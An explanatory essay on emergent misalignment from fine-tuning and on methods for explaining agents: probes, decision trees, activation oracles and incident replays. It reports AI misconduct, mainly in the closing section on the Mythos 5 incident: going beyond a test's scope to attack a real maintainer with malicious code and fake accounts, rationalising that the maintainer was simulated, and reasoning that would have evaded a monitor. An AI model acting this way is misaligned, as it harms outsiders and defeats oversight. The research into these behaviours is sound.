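The behaviour in this experiment is also hard to trace to single examples, because the influence of an old bird name depends on thousands of modern ones. Someone who inspected or tested the 600 examples separately would have judged them nearly harmless. The same happened with a more worrying trait when Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating on tasks, under an instruction to care only about passing the grader. Under that instruction, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time when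 the training data contained only cheating and 15.7% of the time when most of the examples were honest.

### Harmless demonstrations and harmful tasks

Developers usually fine-tune agents on successful demonstrations of ordinary work. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained models on harmless demonstrations of browsing the web or carrying out tasks by writing code. They then gave the models ordinary tasks and harmful ones, such as illegal file sharing.

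| Model and type of task | Ordinary tasks completed, before → after | Harmful tasks completed, before → after | Harmful tasks refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, web | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.7% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4 9B, web | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, web | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| GPT-4o mini, code | 41.1% → 70.2% | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
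| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 50.8% → 83.9% | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

All five models carried out more harmful tasks after training, but their character didn't necessarily change. They had also become better at using a browser or writing code, and harmful tasks take the same skills as harmless ones. After training, Qwen2.5 refused 8 of the 63 harmful web tasks, up from 2, but it also completed 36, up from 9.

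Llama completed more of the 63 harmful web tasks after training, both because it refused fewer and because it got better at the ones it attempted. Before training, it refused 20 and completed 15 of the other 43. Afterwards, it refused 5 and completed 39 of the other 58. At its old completion rate, fewer refusals would have added only about 5 completed tasks, so greater skill accounts for most of the 24 it gained. This assumes that the tasks it used to refuse were as easy as the rest. The numbers are also somewhat unstable, since another table in the study gives the trained Llama a completion rate of 76.2% and no refusals.

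Better instructions can have a similar effect. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) gave agents written procedures for using tools, then tested and improved the procedures using only harmless tasks. The agents then committed more safety violations when given harmful requests. The procedures explain how to order actions and recover from errors, which helps with harmful tasks as well as harmless ones.

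The drop in refusals needs a separate explanation, and Hahm and colleagues point to the first few words of the reply. Before fine-tuning, all of Llama's refusals on the web tasks began with "I cannot". The demonstrations always begin with an action, so training makes the model likely to start with an action and unlikely to refuse. When the researchers forced the fine-tuned model to begin with "I can't", it refused every harmful web task, but its success rate on ordinary ones also fell from 22.4% to 10.3%.

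The model apparently still represented the requests as harmful. A linear probe trained to distinguish harmful from harmless requests scored high on words such as "hacking tools" but low at the end of the input, where the reply begins. Adding the probe's direction to the activations there raised the refusal rate from zero to 95.9%.

A much larger study of ordinary fine-tuning, *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), supports this explanation. It examined 138 models trained on harmless chat, code, maths or medical data. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B originally refused to explain how to rob a bank. After training on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, it began to describe how to plan the robbery. After the same amount of training on maths problems instead, it still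 refused.

Cao and colleagues fitted probes to the original models and applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned ones. At the last token of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in every fine-tuned model. At the last token before the reply, the separation was 38% of its original size in models that refused much less, compared with 87% in the others. Like the driving model that registered an obstacle and kept going, these models still contained the relevant information, but it had less influence on what they did. The probe results don't prove that the models use this information. Also, none of the 138 was trained on demonstrations of tool use.

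Greater skill and a habit of starting the task straight away are therefore enough to explain most of the second result, without a persona. The idea that the model has taken on the persona of an obedient worker would add something only if it predicted more than a drop in refusals, such as unusual answers to questions that don't ask for any work. A direct test would be to give the fine-tuned agents the open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues and measure the toxic persona feature as they answer.

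The results closest to such a test are mixed. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) compared models trained on different sets of tool-use recordings, some harmless and some from a model told to misbehave. All the models got worse on general safety tests by similar amounts, but they differed clearly in how often they misbehaved as agents. This suggests that the general loss of safety and the harmful conduct have separate causes.

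Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, found that training a model to stop refusing in one narrow area can produce emergent misalignment. A habit of compliance may therefore develop into broader misalignment. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, found that training models to be cooperative made them more willing to help with harmful requests. It also made them less agreeable and less caring towards users, the opposite of what one would expect from a cooperative person.

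### Replications and newer models

The original finding has held up in the models where it first appeared and in some newer ones. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) trained four models on secure or insecure code. GPT-4o then rated the models' answers to the eight selected questions from 0 to 100, where 100 meant fully aligned.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
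|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning Qwen3 on secure code lowered its score by 11 points, about a third of the drop after fine-tuning on insecure code. Comparing the insecure-code model only with the original model would therefore overstate the effect of the insecure content.

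Costa and Vicente also had the models answer a questionnaire about morals while playing 100 different characters. Before fine-tuning, 19% of GPT-4o's answers were at one end of the scale or the other. This rose to 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code and to 48% after fine-tuning on secure code. The models also answered less consistently when asked the same question again in the same role. This suggests that fine-tuning damages a model's ability to represent different characters, and may also strengthen one of them.

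Smaller models show the effect of insecure code less consistently. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open-weight models showed it in both of their training runs, and those two each had more than 200 billion parameters. Insecure code may be a weak way to cause the effect, since much smaller models become misaligned after training on bad advice. Li and colleagues found that presenting the same content as code instead of advice reduced its effectiveness by an average of 52.5%.

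Even the control with the security course doesn't always work. When Nadaf trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the original datasets, 1.8% to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the teaching version, which is the reverse of what the inference account predicts. He did find that the first training step pushed the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers when the code was not for teaching, as expected, but this difference didn't show in the answers it wrote after training.

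Schreiber and Goldstein argue that misalignment results from training for too long. In the runs where it appeared, the models had on average learned 93% of the narrow skill before their answers became measurably worse than those of models trained on secure code. Stopping early therefore avoided most of the problem. The harmful change may still have begun earlier, because a small change could have gone unnoticed in the 720 answers they collected from each model.

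Comparing rates of misalignment across studies is risky. Domingues and colleagues tested eight models on 13 training sets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in what they did wrong, for example in how often they deceived users or gave dangerous information. They conclude that the competing explanations remain open, partly because the evidence for each comes from different models, data and training methods.

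### What reinforcement learning adds

Most of these experiments use supervised fine-tuning, but developers also train the most capable agents heavily with reinforcement learning. Imitation therefore explains only part of how those agents behave.

Reinforcement learning can cause emergent misalignment too. Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate answers, without showing it examples of such answers. It became broadly misaligned, and a "bad boy persona" sometimes appeared in its reasoning traces. A reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written example, so this result supports the idea that training strengthens something the model already has. Models rewarded for cheating on real coding problems became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but they didn't show the broad misalignment seen in models trained to give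 bad advice.

Hunter and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. They trained three models to show more of one of 24 traits at a time, and measured how the other traits changed. The side effects of supervised fine-tuning in one model predicted those in the other two fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71. Their correlation with the side effects of reinforcement learning was only 0.42, even though both methods targeted the same traits. If training simply selected a persona with the desired trait, the side effects should depend less on the training method.

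Comparing a model before and after training also becomes harder as the training gets longer. Wang and colleagues studied a brief round of fine-tuning, after which most of GPT-4o's features still meant the same thing. They expect that longer training may change a model's activations too much for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. They also already knew which misbehaviour they were looking for and had questions that brought it out, and they expect that finding an unknown problem this way would be considerably harder.

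## Explaining an agent from the outside

People who use an agent often have no access to its activations or training data, and its stated reasons may have little to do with what it does, as with the driving models. They can still watch it act and get an explanation from an expert or a second model. *Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) presents an explainer of this kind, built around a language model. The explainer needs only a record of what the agent observed and did, plus a short description of its surroundings.

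Their agents, a medic and an engineer, search a simulated disaster site of 20 rooms. The engineer clears rubble, which may hide a victim, and the medic rescues victims once the rubble is gone. Neither knows what a room contains until one of them has visited it. The agents behave in one of three ways. Exploring agents visit every room before they go back to clear rubble or rescue anyone. Greedy agents deal with whatever they find at once. Agents on a fixed route ignore both rubble and victims.

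### From a policy to a sentence

In one of the paper's examples, the engineer is in room (1, 0) and about to go east. An exploring engineer and a greedy one would both make this move, and they would act differently only at the next step. The explanation comes about like this:

1. Zhang and colleagues fit a decision tree to the engineer's behaviour. A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no conditions, each of which leads to another condition or to an action. They train it with DAgger, and the engineer's policy takes the place of the expert who labels new situations.
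2. A program follows the tree for the present situation and lists the conditions on the way to "go east". For an exploring engineer, most of them concern whether certain rooms have been explored. For a greedy one, they concern whether rooms contain rubble.
3. The program puts this list into a prompt for GPT-4, together with the rules of the game, a note on how to read the list, and three sample explanations by a human expert.
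4. GPT-4 writes the explanation. If the list is all about unexplored rooms, it can infer that the engineer is ignoring rubble for now.

The user can then ask follow-up questions, such as what the engineer would do if there were rubble next door.

The lists can be long. One sample has 32 conditions, and only two of them place rubble in a room. The engineer goes east from room (0, 2), which brings it closer to both piles, and the human expert named the nearer pile as its likely goal. The expert didn't know that this was an exploring engineer, according to the sample's label. The explanation is right if the engineer had finished exploring by then, but the list mentions exploration only once, which isn't enough to tell whether it had.

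### How good a copy a tree can be

Copying a network into a readable tree is an older idea. VIPER, which Bastani and colleagues published in 2018, also uses DAgger but gives a situation more weight if a wrong action there could lose more points. If the best action is worth 10 points and the worst 9, a mistake loses at most 1 point. If the worst is worth −90, a mistake can lose 100 points, so the situation counts a hundred times as much. This helps produce a small tree that performs well, but it's less suited to explaining an odd but harmless habit, because leaving the habit out barely lowers the tree's score.

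A tree small enough for people to read is often too small to match a complicated policy. A tree with at most five conditions on any path can distinguish no more than 32 situations, but the 20 rooms can be explored or unexplored in over a million combinations. The rule "go to the nearest unexplored room" fits in one sentence, but a tree that tests one room at a time has to list the cases separately or get some of them wrong.

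Zhang and colleagues found that their trees chose the same action as the original agent 100% of the time for fixed routes, 87% to 96% for greedy agents and 83% to 88% for exploring ones. They attribute part of the shortfall to the trees' lack of memory. If mismatches were independent, a tree with 83% agreement would match ten actions in a row only about 15% of the time.

The system gives no explanation when the tree and the agent choose different actions. This avoids some false explanations, but it leaves about one in six of the exploring engineer's actions unexplained, and those may include the surprising ones that people most want to understand. Even when the tree and the agent choose the same action, their reasons may differ. The tree is also trained by imitation, so it can learn shortcuts like the brake light, although training it with DAgger makes this less likely.

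### What the tree adds

To find out how much the tree contributes, Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4 write explanations from either a sample of the agent's past observations and actions or the current situation alone. They checked the explanations by hand for accuracy and for hallucinations, meaning false information presented as fact.

| Information about the agent's behaviour | Strategy identified, exploring agent | Strategy identified, fixed route | Next action predicted, fixed route | Explanations with hallucinations |
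|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path through the tree | 90% | 80% | 40% | 0% to 15% |
| Sample of past behaviour | 0% | 5% | 65% | about half |
| None | 0% | 0% | 35% | 12% to 60% |

The column for exploring agents covers 20 ambiguous situations like the one in room (1, 0). The last column gives ranges across seven kinds of situation. The averages across these are about 9% with the path and 32% with no information about past behaviour.

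Without the path, GPT-4 had no information about an agent's past behaviour and tended to describe the agent as greedy. It therefore named the right strategy in 70% of ambiguous situations when the agent really was greedy. A test on greedy agents alone would have suggested that the explainer worked fairly well.

The path helped less with details. For exploring agents heading to a distant goal, 90% of the explanations gave the right strategy, but only 25% gave the right room.

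The fixed routes also show that a model can often predict an agent's actions without being able to explain them. From a sample of past behaviour, GPT-4 noticed that the agent kept moving north and south, and it predicted the next action correctly 65% of the time but never gave the right reason for it. When given the path, it usually recognised the fixed route but predicted the next action correctly less often, because the path contains only the conditions behind the current action.

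### Whether people notice a false explanation

Zhang and colleagues showed 40 participants actions, each with two explanations, and asked which explanation was more helpful. Across 1,106 answers, participants preferred the explanations based on the tree to those based on samples of past behaviour and to a mechanical translation of the path into English.

Participants did not prefer explanations by a human expert who knew how the agent behaved. This doesn't show that the two kinds of explanation are equally good, because a test for a preference can miss a small one. The test also measured only how helpful people found the explanations.

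About half of the explanations based on samples contained hallucinations, but participants rated these no less helpful than the accurate ones, even though they could see what the agent did next. Either they didn't notice the errors or they didn't mind them. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that people's opinion of an explanation can't be used to measure its faithfulness.

In a second study, ten people chatted with the explainer for five minutes about each action. They found the chats useful when the agent was exploring but not when it was greedy. Like GPT-4, they had often assumed that the agent would be greedy, so only the exploring agent surprised them.

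Neither study tested whether the explanations helped people predict what the agent would do, since the predictions in the table are GPT-4's. A direct test would be to show one group of people the explanations and another only the actions, then ask both groups what the agent will do in a new situation. Agents that explore would suit this test, because people's first guesses about them tend to be wrong.

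### Models that put activations into words

The tree method works only if the agent's input is a list of separate facts, which rules out camera images and ordinary text. For language models, researchers have trained explainers that take the model's activations as input. This approach requires access to the network but doesn't rely on the model's description of itself.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of a language model to answer questions about activations. The oracle's prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation v from the model under study to the oracle's own activation h:

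h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The scaling gives v the same length as h, so the oracle receives the direction of v but not its original length. The oracle learned from about a million examples, in which it had to describe a model's instructions, answer yes-or-no questions about a text, or predict the words before or after the activations.

The researchers then tried the oracle on models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the network. They also gave it the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. From a harmless prompt, the oracle could identify one model as having been trained on risky financial advice. But most of these models hardly misbehaved on other subjects, so this doesn't show that an oracle would detect emergent misalignment.

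If an activation oracle fails to find a concept, that is weak evidence that the concept is absent, as with a linear probe. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes a concept's presence in the activations from an oracle's ability to put it into words.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models to explain activations without using questions. The verbaliser turns an activation into a short English description, and the reconstructor turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the reconstructed activation is close to the original. The method works like a sparse autoencoder with English text in place of the list of features. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

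Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can be good enough to rebuild an activation and still be false. Suppose the verbaliser writes "the user is a lawyer" whenever the text is formal and "the user is a student" whenever it is casual. The reconstructor can learn this code and rebuild both activations perfectly, whoever the users are. Two features of the training keep the descriptions in readable English, but neither checks whether they are true.

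The verbaliser may also just paraphrase the text the model is reading. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on twelve models with a secret word. The word appeared in the descriptions at 14% to 27% of positions but never in the prompts, so the verbaliser must have got it from the activations.

Interventions provide better evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a description indicating that a model writing a couplet planned to end it with "rabbit". They changed the word to "mouse", reconstructed an activation from each version, and steered the model with the difference. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. In a second test, they changed a description from "even numbers are rewarded" to "even numbers are penalized", and the model's choices changed. They take this as evidence about what the model believed.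 Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit may act like a new instruction, in which case the result shows that the activation affects the choice but not that the activation encodes a belief.

In the case closest to an agent's work, the researchers rigged a tool to return an answer different from the model's earlier one. The model ignored the tool and repeated its earlier answer. The descriptions indicated that it was relying on that stored answer. On their own they would have been only plausible, but a separate analysis of which internal features had influenced the output confirmed them.

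### Replaying an agent's misconduct

Investigators can also explain an incident by restarting the agent from the same point with different information. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, did this after a cybersecurity test in July 2026. In the test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

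Mythos 5 also went through reinforcement learning, so imitation alone can't account for what it did.

During the attack, Mythos 5 called its targets "personas", as if they were part of the exercise, so it may have attacked because it took them for simulated people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, the model condenses its work so far into a summary and continues from there. The investigators took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and removed words that wrongly described real people as simulated. They then added random combinations of up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was real.

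Mythos 5 resumed the task from the edited summary. Another model simulated the responses to its commands, so nothing reached the real internet. In separate trials, the investigators gave Mythos 5 the same summary and asked whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the attack was within the scope of the task.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that attacking would be harmful and out of scope, but its behaviour didn't change. With all 16, it continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 runs. When the investigators also added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25. Only the explicit prohibition visibly changed its behaviour, even though the clarifications gave facts that would justify one.

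The simple explanation fails this test, at least if it implies that correcting the model's information would have stopped it. Järviniemi and colleagues propose that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", starting from the conclusion that allowed it to continue the task and then finding arguments for it. When they asked it whether the maintainer was real, it often said no and gave reasons that proved nothing. In 90% of its answers it pointed to a file that people commonly add to a project when they use an AI coding assistant. Some of its other arguments were circular, for instance that a proper exercise would never require an attack on a real person. The investigators listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all favouring the view that the maintainer was simulated. Lack of ability is unlikely to explain these arguments, because less capable Claude models used them less often.

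The cause of this tendency is less certain. Järviniemi and colleagues, who had no access to the details of the models' training, suspect that it rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish a task.

The replays also have limits. They all begin with the attack already under way, so they show what would have stopped it but not what would have prevented it. The clarifications were added in random combinations, so nobody can tell which one changed the model's answers. Everything in a replay was simulated, so a model that said it was in a simulation was right, even if its summary gave it no good reason to think so. The investigators left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their main comparison because it suspected a simulation too often.

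Other models besides Mythos 5 also showed a gap between answers and actions. Six of the seven models in the comparison often continued the attack in circumstances where they said it would harm real people. But when the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap remained clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

A second set of tests put eight models in 100 invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the newer Claude models in at most 0.3%. The newer models may be better behaved, or they may have recognised the test. In just 2% of runs, Mythos 5 considered that someone might be testing its alignment, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. Replays can't easily distinguish between these explanations, because they work only if the model believes the scene is real.

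Bad arguments can also mislead a second model that reads the agent's reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in a similar incident, Anthropic's automated monitor would probably not have raised an alarm, because the reasoning made the attack look acceptable.
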